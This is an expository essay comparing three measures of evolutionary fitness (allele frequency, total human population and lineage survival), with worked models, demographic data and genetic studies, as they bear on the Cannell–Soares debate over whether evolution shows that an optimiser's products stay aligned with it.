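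A driver on the X chromosome instead fills the population with females, and it threatens extinction only when too few males remain to mate with them. Until then, it may help the population grow, for the same reason that the group with extra daughters grew faster. Some models find that an X driver that spreads without taking over makes a population larger and longer-lived. So a driver that spreads at the expense of its rivals doesn't always harm the species, and its effect on the species has no bearing on whether it spreads.

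Biologists have found such drivers in nature. The review *Sex chromosome meiotic drive* (2001) describes sex-chromosome drive or its genetic equivalent in plants, mammals and flies. *Hoisted with his own petard* (Ma, Knoles and colleagues, 2022) examines an X driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila affinis*. Males with the driver and a susceptible Y chromosome typically produce more than 95% daughters.

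Biologists have also observed suppressors in many species with driving X chromosomes, according to the review. In another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, an X driver called Paris spread rapidly from the Indian Ocean through east Africa as far as Egypt and left populations mostly female. Within years, suppressors followed and brought the sex ratio back to normal. Suppressors spread quickly in such populations partly because sons are so valuable when males are scarce.

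Drivers that don't change the sex ratio can meet the same resistance. Segregation Distorter is a group of linked genes that kills sperm carrying the rival chromosome if that chromosome has a particular target. Chang, Handler and Fuda (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, found that suppressors had stopped its spread in a natural population. But Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2025), in *Drive, suppression, and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, note that some drivers have lasted a long time in nature without being suppressed, contrary to theoretical predictions.

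### Adaptation that leads to extinction

An allele can damage its species even when it is inherited in the usual way. Rankin and colleagues model animals that fight over breeding sites. An animal that fights more than its neighbours wins more sites, so selection increases fighting, although fighting uses up resources that could have gone into offspring. In their example, fighting only slightly reduces the species' density when it has no competitors. But when a second species that doesn't fight competes for the same resources, the fighting and the competition together drive the first species extinct, though neither would alone.

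Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when adaptation by itself drives a population to extinction. Rankin and López-Sepulcre asked in 2005 how common this is in nature, and the later paper still treats the question as open. The evidence from living species is suggestive. Rankin and colleagues mention that yellowjacket wasp species with more conflict inside their colonies tend to have smaller colonies, though a smaller colony is still far from extinction. Biologists have observed drivers, skewed broods and suppressors, but the extinctions of wild species in this debate come from models.

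One reason may be that such extinctions are hard to detect. A species that died out this way would leave a few fossils with no sign of the allele responsible, and the species available for study are the ones that survived. Suppressors may also prevent many such extinctions. The lack of a confirmed case therefore doesn't show that allele frequency is the wrong measure, but it does mean that genes like A are better established as a possible cause of extinction than as a common one.

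### Can extinction count as a win?

Many people find it absurd to call gene A a success. One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* imagined a gene that reduced a population from a million to ten while its share rose to 100%. That gene would have the highest possible score on allele frequency. The commenter asked what the score would be if the species then died out. Cannell similarly warned against any definition of peak fitness that doesn't rank the most obviously successful species first. He replied to the example of gene A that such a gene could fail in the long run if it was too successful.

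Defenders of allele frequency say it describes what selection keeps, not whether the result is good for anyone. When someone called drivers and self-inflicted extinctions failure modes, a defender asked by what standard they were failures. Selection within a species has no foresight, so it keeps promoting gene A in generation 82 even if the population will collapse by generation 188. Another commenter said that a simulation or a convincing argument that B becomes common in Benson-Tilles's example would change his mind. Nobody produced either, and nobody could under the example's assumptions, because the effects that A and B have on everyone cancel out.

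Allele frequency is undefined after complete extinction, because no copies of any version of the gene are left and A's share is zero divided by zero. It can score every generation up to the last one, but judging the extinction itself as a bad outcome requires another measure, such as total population or lineage survival.

Cannell is therefore right that allele frequency is a poor test of whether a species has done well, but it can still be a good account of how selection built the species. His further claim, that selection between larger groups would act against genes like A, depends on how strong such selection is. In their later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Benson-Tilles gave up the idea that evolution has a utility function (a ranking of possible futures from better to worse). He kept the claim that evolution selects for something, and using allele frequency as the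 measure requires only that.

### What it can tell us about people

Allele frequency can't give humanity as a whole a score. The frequencies of a gene's alleles always add up to 100%, so one allele can become more common only if others become less common. If every human had twice as many children, the total would still be 100%.

Allele frequency can be used to judge individuals, as Benson-Tilles does. He thinks people plainly pass up chances to make their own genes more common relative to others', often knowingly. In most cases, this is nearly the same as claiming that people fail to maximize their inclusive fitness relative to others'. With fair inheritance, a person raises the share of her distinctive alleles by having more children than average or by helping her relatives to do so, though her children don't change the frequency of an allele that everyone already has.

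Allele frequency makes the highest possible score especially easy to picture. If all of one person's alleles reached 100%, every human would be a genetic copy of that person. Benson-Tilles says this idea revolts him, and he expects others feel the same. Like the offers Soares imagined, it tests people's reactions to something nobody has faced. But this revulsion is hard to reconcile with the view that people want their genes to spread as far as possible.

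Allele frequency is most informative about particular variants, whose rise and fall geneticists can now estimate in living populations. Most of this work uses polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical effects of many variants to predict a trait, usually with limited accuracy.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used the genealogies and DNA of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Their genetic score for educational attainment explained only 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' schooling, but women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. People with higher scores also had children later. The link between score and number of children disappeared when the researchers excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger and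 men aged 22 or younger.

Kong and colleagues then calculated how fast the average score should fall, using the same logic as the rule for p′. Women in the sample had 2.84 children on average. Dividing 0.084 by 2.84, then by two because a mother supplies half of a child's genes, gives a fall of about 0.015 standard deviations per generation from the mothers' side. The result depends only on the ratio of these two numbers, so it would be the same if everyone had twice as many children. After adding the fathers' side and allowing for later births, the researchers predicted a fall of 0.0104 standard deviations per decade. The average score among people born from 1940 onwards had fallen by 0.0122 per decade, which matches the prediction within the margin of error.

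One variant in the study also illustrates how little allele frequency has to do with what people value. It marks a reversed stretch of chromosome 17 and is associated with less education, but its carriers tend to have more children and to have them earlier. The variant is therefore fitter as measured by allele frequency, though few people would choose it for its link to schooling.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, found a similar pattern in 409,629 British people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a large research database of volunteers' health and genes. They tested 33 polygenic scores across two generations. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The effects were strongest among poorer people and younger parents, and reversed among older parents.

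These results depend heavily on the society in which people live. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a collection of about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. After industrialization, people with higher incomes tended to have fewer children than people with lower incomes across much of the world. The rule for allele frequency stayed the same, but variants that help people earn more may have gone from becoming more common to becoming less common. Kong and colleagues likewise warn that the selection they measured could change direction in a different environment.

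Selection on some variants has been steadier. The review *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* reports that studies of hundreds of thousands of people have linked dozens of places in the genome to how many children people have. One of the strongest links is with *FADS*, a group of genes involved in processing fats. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* estimates that one allele in this group has had a roughly constant advantage of about 1% in Europe, perhaps because it suits the plant-heavy diet that came with farming. In the simple model used for gene A, an allele with a 1% advantage would need more than 900 generations to rise from a frequency of 1% to 99%.

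The slow pace also matters for an argument that several people make in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment*. They say that low birth rates will correct themselves, because people who love having children will leave more descendants and their alleles will become more common. The reasoning is sound if such preferences are partly genetic and the conditions favouring them last. But at the rate that Kong and colleagues measured in Iceland, the average score would take about a thousand years to shift by one standard deviation. If they are right that the full genetic component of education is changing almost three times as fast, the shift would still take more than 350 years. Alleles for wanting children might spread faster than that, but the contraceptive pill has existed for less than 70 years.

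## Total population as the measure

The simplest measure of how humanity as a whole has done is the number of people alive. Neither of the genetic measures can be applied to a whole species. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses UN data, puts the world population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026.

### Cannell's argument from numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell scores humans by something like the number of copies of their defining genes. Each person carries two copies of nearly every gene, so this number is about twice the population. A score of 1 means mild success, which he equates with the expected result for a randomly chosen great ape species. He says humans score more than four orders of magnitude higher, or over 10,000.

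Cannell says Soares's argument from how human minds work is an example of the naive engineer fallacy, which is criticizing one detail of a design while ignoring how well the design performs. He thinks a brain that consciously pursued only fitness would probably have been a poor design. He doesn't see contraception as a problem for his view either. He says people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years and many premodern peoples knew of contraceptive herbs, yet the population still grew.

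Cannell also expects many individuals to fail, because selection works only if some members of a species reproduce less than others. He regards these failures as part of the search for better designs. The species keeps going because of a "defense in depth", a set of mechanisms that each fail in many people but seldom all fail together. The last of these is the conscious wish for descendants. Cannell sees it in the old nobility, with their talk of bloodlines, and in an imagined Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. If the other mechanisms failed too often, the genes of people with this wish would become more common.

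Cannell counts only extinction as a failure of alignment. In such a failure, a species would become intelligent, stop reproducing and die out, leaving its ruins behind. Nobody has found the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. He admits that we could hardly have found ourselves in a species that had already failed in this way, but he thinks we would see the remains of others if such failures were common.

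One commenter replied that the lack of ruins could have other explanations. Intelligence might be so rare that no earlier species got far enough to fail. Or the first species to get that far might usually become non-biological, so that a planet has only one such transition. The lack of ruins is therefore weak evidence that the transition is safe, since there would also be no ruins if no other species had attempted it.

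Human population growth is better evidence. Cannell points out that the environment in which human brains evolved ended about 10,000 years ago. If human desires led to reproductive success only in that environment, we might have expected the population to fall afterward, but it grew enormously.

Cannell says the details of the objective don't matter, because humans succeed by any reasonable version of it. But his argument only works with a measure on which a species can do well or badly, which rules out allele frequency and makes population the obvious choice.

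### Checking the figure

Cannell's figure is correct for the apes alive today. The world's 8.3 billion humans outnumber any species with fewer than 830,000 members by more than 10,000 to one, and every other great ape species is well below that size. Chimpanzees and western gorillas number a few hundred thousand each and Bornean orangutans around 100,000, though these estimates are rough because the animals live in dense forest. Humans outnumber a species of 300,000 by about 28,000 to one, and they outnumber the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra, which has fewer than 1,000 members, by more than eight million to one.

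The comparison overstates humans' lead, though. Apes are scarce partly because people hunted them and cleared their forests, which reduced the number Cannell divides by. If a typical ape species once had three million members, there would be about 2,800 times as many humans today, which is less than four orders of magnitude but still a very large lead.

### How numbers grew while births fell

The world's population has roughly doubled since the mid-1970s, even though families have become smaller. Frank Swiaczny, a demographer at Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, says in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* that women had an average of four children in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2.

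The world's population could grow because people were living much longer. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives a worldwide life expectancy of 46.4 years in 1950 and 73.8 years in 2026. Longer lives raise the population directly, since more generations are alive at once. Lower death rates among children also mean that more girls survive to become mothers.

The net reproduction rate combines births with survival. About 49% of newborns are girls. To estimate the rate, we multiply the average number of births per woman by 0.49, then by the share of girls who survive to the usual age of motherhood. The table uses illustrative values for three stages of the change.

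| Stage | Births per woman | Girls who survive | Net reproduction rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many births, many deaths | 5 | 42% | about 1.0 |
| Many births, fewer deaths | 5 | 78% | about 1.9 |
| Few births, few deaths | 2.2 | 95% | about 1.0 |

In the first stage, women have five children each, but so many girls die that each generation of women only just replaces itself. In the second, women have the same number of children and the population nearly doubles each generation. In the third, women have fewer than half as many children as in the first but replace themselves just as well.

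For most of history, the net reproduction rate must have been close to 1. Suppose the population grew from five million to one billion in the 10,000 years before 1800. That 200-fold increase over 400 generations of 25 years requires an average rate of only about 1.013, or 1,013 women for every thousand in the previous generation. If women typically had five children, then nearly six in ten girls must have died before they could have children of their own.

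Birth rates are lower today than in earlier centuries, but the net reproduction rate is near its usual level, with women roughly replacing themselves. The rate was unusually high in between, when death rates had fallen but birth rates had not yet followed. The population is now more than a thousand times as large as it was before farming.

People wanted food, clean water and medicine, and they wanted their children to survive. Getting these things raised the human population enormously. Cannell can cite this growth as evidence that evolved desires still led to reproductive success in a new environment. But once most children survived, people also used contraception to have small families, as Soares would expect of creatures that don't care about fitness.

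Choice explains the slowdown in human population growth better than scarcity does. Animals that reach the limit of what their environment can support, as an invasive species does after a population explosion, usually die younger or fail to breed because food is short. In humans, births fell while life expectancy rose and food became more plentiful. If scarcity were the only cause of the slowdown, we could learn little from it about what people want.

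### Why the total keeps rising

A population can keep growing for decades after its net reproduction rate falls to 1, because earlier high birth rates have left it with many young people who have not yet had children. Demographers call this population momentum.

Suppose everyone lives to exactly 75 and has children soon after turning 25. Each generation has been twice the size of the one before, so there are four million people under 25, two million aged 25 to 49 and one million aged 50 to 74. Couples then suddenly start having just enough children to replace themselves.

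Twenty-five years later, the four million young people have moved into the middle group and had four million children, and the two million who were in the middle group have moved into the oldest. The population has grown from seven million to ten million. The last column of the table shows the result if each new generation is instead 10% smaller than its parents'.

| Years after the change | Population if couples exactly replace themselves | Population if each generation is 10% smaller |
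| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.0 million | 7.0 million |
| 25 | 10.0 million | 9.6 million |
| 50 | 12.0 million | 10.8 million |
| 75 | 12.0 million | 9.8 million |
| 100 | 12.0 million | 8.8 million |

Even the population that doesn't replace itself grows for 50 years. Momentum can also make a population shrink. After a long period of low birth rates, there are few young women, so the population keeps shrinking for some time even if each of them has enough children to replace herself.

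Real countries show the same effect. The Population Reference Bureau counts 121 countries and territories with birth rates at or below replacement level. The Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ reports that the bureau expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than now. In India, Mexico, Nepal and the Philippines, about a quarter of the population is still under 15.

Because of population momentum, total population responds slowly to changes in behavior and is a rather misleading guide to how people behave now. The eight billion people alive today are largely the result of choices made by their parents and grandparents, many of whom had little access to modern contraception. If the argument from evolution is about what people do once they can control their reproduction, current births are more relevant than the current total.

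### Where the total is heading

The UN's latest full set of projections, from 2024, has the world population peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and declining to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to a summary by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the peak will come this century. A decade earlier, the UN put that probability at around 30%.

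More than two-thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population, according to Economics Observatory, and the growth the UN expects before world population peaks comes largely from population momentum.

Some economists think the peak will come sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University argue that humanity is probably already below replacement. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), they studied birth rates in 236 countries and territories since 1950, splitting each country's trend into a part shared with other countries and a part specific to that country. They found that 219 of the country-specific trends point downwards and none is levelling off. The Latvian news site MixNews (2026) reports that they expect the population to peak at about nine billion in 2056 if current trends continue.

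Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that women now have about 2.2 births each or fewer, which is close to the UN estimate of about 2.25 reported by MixNews. If 95% of girls survive to the usual age of motherhood, replacement takes about 2.15 births per woman, so a difference of 0.1 can put the world above or below replacement. The familiar figure of 2.1 applies to countries where almost every girl survives. Global fertility may already have fallen below replacement, but nobody can measure births in every country precisely enough to be sure.

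The forecasts differ more because they depend on how far birth rates will fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes birth rates back up to replacement level. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in family plans also have large effects. If half the women in a country each have one fewer child, an average of 1.8 falls to 1.3. Their best guess is that the rate will settle near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in northern Europe, but they stress that nobody knows whether it will recover.

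In a UN scenario with low birth rates, the population reaches a similar peak of 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The consultancy doesn't expect the UN to adopt such an extreme forecast, but it points out that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024.

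Cannell's figure would hold through this century under all of these forecasts. If a typical great ape species has 300,000 members, humans would score about 34,000 at the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion people and about 23,000 with seven billion in 2100. Their score would fall below 10,000 only if the population dropped below three billion.

Low birth rates could eventually bring the world population back down to about five million. With 1.5 births per woman, a rate already common in rich countries, and 97% of girls surviving, the net reproduction rate is about 0.71. At that rate, once population momentum has run out, a population of nine billion would fall below three billion in a little over three generations and to about five million after 22 generations, or roughly 650 years. Nobody is forecasting this, and a great deal could change in 650 years, including which people have the most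 children.

When commenters on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* raised possible disasters, Cannell replied that predictions about the future are not evidence about how evolution has done so far. He is right that a decline in 2100 can't lower today's score. But today's birth rates aren't predictions, and they weaken his claim, made in a footnote, that the human score is probably rising faster than any species' ever has and that humans are on course to become the most successful species ever if current trends continue. Population growth is now slowing. StatisticsTimes gives a growth rate of 0.83% for 2026 and expects 0.5% by 2046.

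The recent fall in birth rates also complicates an argument against Cannell. One commenter noted that people tend to have fewer children as they become richer and better educated, and took this as a sign of what humans do with more power over their lives. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.

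Birth control may partly explain the fall in birth rates. *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that its effect was delayed because contraceptives were much harder for many people to obtain in practice than simple accounts imply. That would support Soares's argument, because it would mean that many people had smaller families once they could choose to. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick themselves suspect that the cause is modern life in general, which they say makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children.

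### Counting by heads, weight and energy

Cannell compares humans with other apes, but humans are not especially numerous among all living things. The most numerous known species may be the ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter communis*. There are roughly 10²⁸ of its cells, more than a billion billion for every human. If fitness is measured by total population, this bacterium beats humans by far more than humans beat chimpanzees.

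Few people would accept this as evidence that the bacterium is more successful. A bacterium needs almost no food or space, so a count of individuals favours tiny organisms. The count also depends on what we call an individual. An aspen grove that grows from a single root system could count as one tree or as thousands.

Counting by total weight avoids that problem, because the grove weighs the same either way. But humans are again far from first, since most of the weight of living things is in plants, especially trees, which grow large partly because they compete with one another for light.

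Humans do much better among mammals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich say in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of all mammals. One commenter on Cannell's essay proposed total body weight as a rough measure of evolutionary success and concluded that only cattle beat humans. That is plausible, since there are about 1.5 billion cattle, and they outweigh humanity if the average animal weighs more than about five and a half times as much as the average person.

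Another option is to count the energy that passes through a species. That measure favours algae and grasses, because most energy is lost at each step up the food chain. It also counts some energy more than once. The energy in a blade of grass counts for the grass, then part of it counts again for the cow that eats it and again for the person who eats the beef.

Humans rank much higher if we include the energy they control outside their bodies. Wood Mackenzie expects the world's energy use to rise by 8% to 717 exajoules a year in 2035. That implies about 664 exajoules a year now, or 21 terawatts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together use about 0.8 terawatts. People therefore use about 25 times as much energy in engines, buildings and factories as in their own bodies, a ratio that probably no other species approaches.

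Energy use is a good measure of human power over the planet, but it has little to do with reproduction. A country could double its energy use while its population shrank. The argument from evolution needs a measure of what selection rewarded.

Boudry and Friederich call humans the most dominant species on Earth because humans and their livestock far outweigh other mammals, and because human decisions determine the fate of many wild species. They attribute this dominance to intelligence, particularly that of people working together. Dominance is a reasonable way to define success, but a species can be dominant without reproducing as fast as it could.

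### What livestock show

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich explain. By that test, a dairy cow is fully domesticated, while most house cats are not, because they choose their own mates. Farmers decide which cows breed, how often and with which bulls, so cattle are numerous mainly because people want to buy beef and milk.

Total population can be a misleading guide to a creature's mind. Cows have been very successful by this measure, but that doesn't show that they want many calves or are good at raising them. If people switched to beef grown in factories, the number of cattle could collapse without any change in how cows think or behave. Tractors and cars similarly reduced the number of horses and mules in the United States from more than 20 million around 1915 to only a few million by 1960.

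Someone could say that cattle genes have cleverly got humans to copy them. Boudry and Friederich consider the same idea about cocker spaniels, whose genes could be described as manipulating breeders by making puppies irresistibly cute. They say this description isn't strictly wrong but is misleading, because the breeders' preferences already explain the floppy ears.

Cannell can reply that no other species breeds humans the way humans breed cattle, and that human numbers grew because of what human brains can do, such as inventing farming and vaccines. This difference makes human numbers more relevant to human minds than cattle numbers are to the minds of cows. But it also means that we need to know how a species became numerous before we can infer anything about its aims from its numbers.

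### Compared with whom?

Comparing humans with all life mostly measures body size and position in the food chain. It would rank bacteria and trees above every animal that has ever had a mind, so it can't help us judge how minds affect reproduction.

Other apes make a better comparison. They are similar in size to humans, descend from the same ancestors, and also have few young and raise them slowly. A large difference in population is therefore more likely to reflect what is distinctive about humans, including their brains. The main drawback is that humans have reduced ape populations.

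Comparing humans now with earlier humans avoids that drawback and changes the result. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for all but the last 10,000 or so it probably never numbered more than several million. On Cannell's measure, five million people would score only about 17 against an ape species of 300,000, and less if apes were more common then. The measure would therefore have shown only modest success for about 97% of the species' existence.

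Most of the growth in human population since farming began came from crops, tools, sanitation and medicine, which people pass on by teaching, and not from a comparable improvement in human brains. Cannell could reply that selection produced the ability to build up such knowledge, and that its benefits took time to appear. Even so, his figure of more than 10,000 reflects the combined effect of brains and accumulated culture.

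The argument about AI concerns what an evolved mind does when it becomes far more powerful, so the most useful comparison is with earlier humans, who had brains much like ours but far less power. As human power grew, the population first rose more than a thousandfold, then births fell to roughly replacement level. Soares's prediction that minds with new powers stop serving the process that built them fits only the fall in births. Cannell's claim of enormous success fits the population growth much better than the fall in births, which is still too recent to show whether the population will stabilize or decline.

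## Survival of the lineage as the measure

Lineage survival distinguishes a humanity with ten years left from one with ten million, which a census cannot do. Grace uses a broad version of this measure to defend humanity's record against the charge that people who cared about their genes would now be raising fifty children each. She replies that natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist. The things we find in the world are those that arise easily, last, or produce more things like themselves. Genes do this very well, but so do memorable ideas and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. On this view, having children is only one way to keep existing. Grace admits that this may not be the dictionary definition of natural selection.

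The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* describes how the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard reached a similar position through problems in biology. Offspring are hard to count when it is unclear where one organism ends and the next begins, as with aspens and other plants that spread as clones, or with termites and the fungus that lives in their colonies. Some philosophers and biologists also argue that certain living systems adapt without reproducing at all. Bouchard therefore proposed that one lineage is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for a given length of time. A lineage that reproduces more will often last longer, but under this definition reproduction matters only as a means of persisting.

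Many biologists and philosophers reject persistence as a measure of fitness. Neto and Doolittle report that they insist fitness involves differences in reproduction, and that even some who accept selection for persistence doubt it can be repeated often enough to produce complex adaptations. A hard rock outlasts a soft one, but it doesn't leave a new generation of rocks, some of them harder still, for the weather to sort again. Brains evolved through a great many rounds of copying and sorting. The dispute also covers living systems. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, 2026) lists microbial communities and tumours among the systems that persist without clear reproduction or inheritance at the relevant level. Still, persistence describes what is left in the world better than it explains how selection built the human mind.

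### Genes, families and species

"Lineage" can mean a gene's line of copies, a person's descendants or a species, and one of these can die out while another survives. A woman who has one child passes on only one of her two copies of each gene, so the other copy's line ends with her even though her family line continues. Neanderthals died out as a separate population about 40,000 years ago, but some of their genes and family lines survive in the many people alive today who carry pieces of their DNA.

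Masel, Smith and colleagues define a genetic lineage in *Q&A* as all the copies of a position in the DNA that descend from one original mutation. One allele can have two lineages, because the same mutation can happen twice. Biologists who say that fitness belongs to lineages usually mean genetic lineages in this sense. Akçay and Van Cleve (2016) argue in *There is no fitness but fitness, and the lineage is its bearer* that inclusive fitness is ordinary Darwinian fitness averaged over all the circumstances that members of a gene lineage experience. A gene for helping sisters, for example, is sometimes in the sister who helps and sometimes in the one who receives help.

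Despite its title, their paper does not support judging humans by how long the species lasts. It is much closer to the measures that count genes. According to Masel and colleagues, the growth rate of a rare mutant's lineage can have the same formula as inclusive fitness.

Survival of the lineage matters for some genes. A gene that changes the mutation rate doesn't directly affect how many offspring its carrier leaves, but it affects how well later generations do. Masel and colleagues credit Ilan Eshel with working out in 1973 that the success of such genes depends on the lineage's long-run survival.

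### The chance that a line survives

Mathematicians use a branching process to study the survival of lineages. In this model, each member of a lineage independently leaves a random number of offspring. The simplest version draws that number from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at some average rate. If the average number of offspring is m, a member's chance of leaving none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718.

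Let s be the chance that a line with one founder never dies out. Each of the founder's offspring starts a line of its own, which also survives with chance s. The number of offspring whose lines survive therefore has a Poisson distribution with an average of m × s. The founder's line dies out only if that number is zero, which has a chance of e^(−ms). So

s = 1 − e^(−ms)

Zero always solves this equation. If m is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which is the chance of survival.

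| Average offspring (m) | Chance of surviving forever (s) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | One copy of a gene in a stable population |
| 1.1 | about 18% | A copy with a 10% advantage |
| 2 | about 80% | All of one person's descendants in a stable population |

In a stable population, people have an average of two children and pass a given gene copy to an average of one of them, so m is 2 for a family line but only 1 for a gene copy.

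A line that replaces itself on average (m = 1) is certain to die out eventually, even though the average size of such lines stays at one. The average holds because a few lines grow while most disappear. After ten generations, about 84% of these lines have gone and the rest average about six members. In a real, finite population, one copy of a gene can eventually replace all the others, but any given copy is very unlikely to be the one that does.

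Individual bad luck is mostly a danger to small lines. A copy with a 10% advantage still disappears more than four times out of five when it starts alone. If there are ten such copies, the chance that at least one of their lines survives is about 86%, and with a hundred it is almost certain.

### Fewer but safer offspring

Two kinds of organism can leave the same average number of offspring but differ in whether their lineages survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey, who define an organism's fitness by how all its possible lines of descent would grow in the long run. Organisms of one kind always leave exactly one offspring, while those of the other kind have an even chance of leaving none or two. Both average one, but the first lineage continues forever and the second is certain to die out.

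A line can have a better chance of surviving despite a lower average number of offspring. Suppose a gambler leaves four offspring half the time and none the other half, an average of 2, while a careful organism leaves two offspring 90% of the time and none otherwise, an average of 1.8. The careful organism's line has an 89% chance of surviving forever and the gambler's has 46%, so the careful type is fitter by lineage survival. But after ten generations the gambler's line has an expected size of 1,024, against 357 for the careful one. If a large population contained plenty of both, and each organism's luck were independent, the gamblers would take over and be fitter by allele frequency.

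Having many members doesn't protect a line from swings between good and bad years that affect everyone. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, which the encyclopedia repeats, one organism leaves two offspring every year while another alternates between one and three. After ten generations, the first has 1,024 descendants (the entry gives 512, which is the number after nine) and the second has 243. Growth multiplies over time, so a single generation with no survivors ends the line, however many members it had. Masel and colleagues describe plants that reduce this risk by letting some seeds lie dormant for a season. Their numbers grow more slowly in wet years, but one drought doesn't kill all their offspring.

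A small family could be a similar precaution for humans if children with fewer siblings were more likely to have descendants of their own. Testing this requires evidence about real families.

### How family lines merge

After enough generations, survival stops distinguishing one family line from another. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, so within a few dozen generations a family tree has more places than there were people alive at the time. The same ancestors must appear many times, and different people's trees must share ancestors.

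The statistician Joseph Chang calculated how quickly this happens if people choose partners at random. Steve Olson's *Research on Ancestry* explains his result that the most recent common ancestor of a population of N people lived about log₂ N generations ago. For a million people, that is about 20 generations, or 500 years.

Real people don't choose partners at random from the whole world. John Hawks' *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* points out that humans had reached Australia and Papua by 50,000 years ago, and that if a group stayed completely isolated, the common ancestor would have lived much earlier. But Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, found recent common ancestors even in models that allowed for social groups and geographical separation, because occasional marriages between groups are enough to connect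 them. Olson says the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today probably lived in the first millennium BC, and possibly in the first millennium AD. A few thousand years before that, each person was an ancestor either of everyone alive today or of no one alive today.

Suppose two women lived in that earlier period, one with eight children and the other with one, and both have living descendants. Both are now ancestors of all eight billion people, so they score the same on lineage survival. Neither lineage can now end unless the whole species does.

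Their genetic contributions can still differ greatly. Matsen and Evans (2008), in *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?*, draw a tiny family tree in which one person is an ancestor of everyone two generations later, but none of that person's copies of the gene they follow has survived. The table above shows the same contrast, since a family line has about an 80% chance of lasting and a single gene copy in the same population has none. (Matsen and Evans put the share of people who become common ancestors at 86%, but that is the chance of having at least one child, and some of those children's lines die out.)

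### What a count of children predicts

Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, measured these differences in two parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus, mostly from church records. They estimated how much people born between 1575 and 1735 had each contributed to their parish's gene pool in 1990, about ten generations later. About 73% had contributed nothing. Those with descendants in the parish had contributed 0.1% on average, and one man 0.6%.

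A loss of 73% is far above the 20% that the Poisson model predicts for family lines. One reason is that more than half of the people in the study had no grandchildren, often because they died young or never had children. Another is that the researchers counted only descendants who lived in the parish. Among descendants who didn't continue a line there, about 40% had moved away, and many of them may have had families elsewhere.

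Young and colleagues then tested how well simple facts about a person's life predicted that person's contribution.

| Fact about the person | Variation in genetic contribution explained |
| --- | --- |
| Length of life | 13% |
| Number of children | 28% |
| Number of children who reached adulthood | 32% |
| Number of grandchildren | 57% |

The number of children is a useful but rough guide to a person's genetic legacy. The number of grandchildren is a much better guide, partly because it reflects one more generation of luck. *The legacy of privilege* finds the same in spotted hyenas of both sexes.

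The study of Swiss families does not support the idea that having a small family is a precaution for the lineage's survival. Children from larger families each contributed slightly more to the later population, when they should have contributed less if their parents had spread their care too thinly. These families lived before modern contraception, in farming villages where many children died, so the finding may not hold for couples today. Still, the claim that small families are good for long-run survival needs evidence, and this study is mild evidence against it.

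### How long species last

Survival is a more informative measure for a whole species, because it has not yet merged with anything else. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Palaeontologists often estimate that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, though estimates vary widely because the fossil record is patchy and it is hard to say when one species becomes another. *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million years with simple stone tools.

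By this standard, humans are still fairly young. If mammal species died out at a constant rate and lasted a million years on average, about 74% of them would reach 300,000 years, roughly the current age of our species, so getting this far is neither a remarkable success nor a sign of failure.

Our record of survival does provide some evidence about natural dangers. If volcanoes, asteroids, disease and climate together killed off a species like ours once every 100,000 years on average, the chance of surviving for 300,000 years would be only about 5%. The real rate is probably lower, although our survival is weaker evidence than it looks, for the reason Cannell admitted about his missing ruins.

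The survival record provides much less evidence about dangers that people create. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, or less than 0.03% of the species' history. Someone who judged humans by lineage survival in 1900 could not have learned from the previous 300,000 years how people would handle such weapons.

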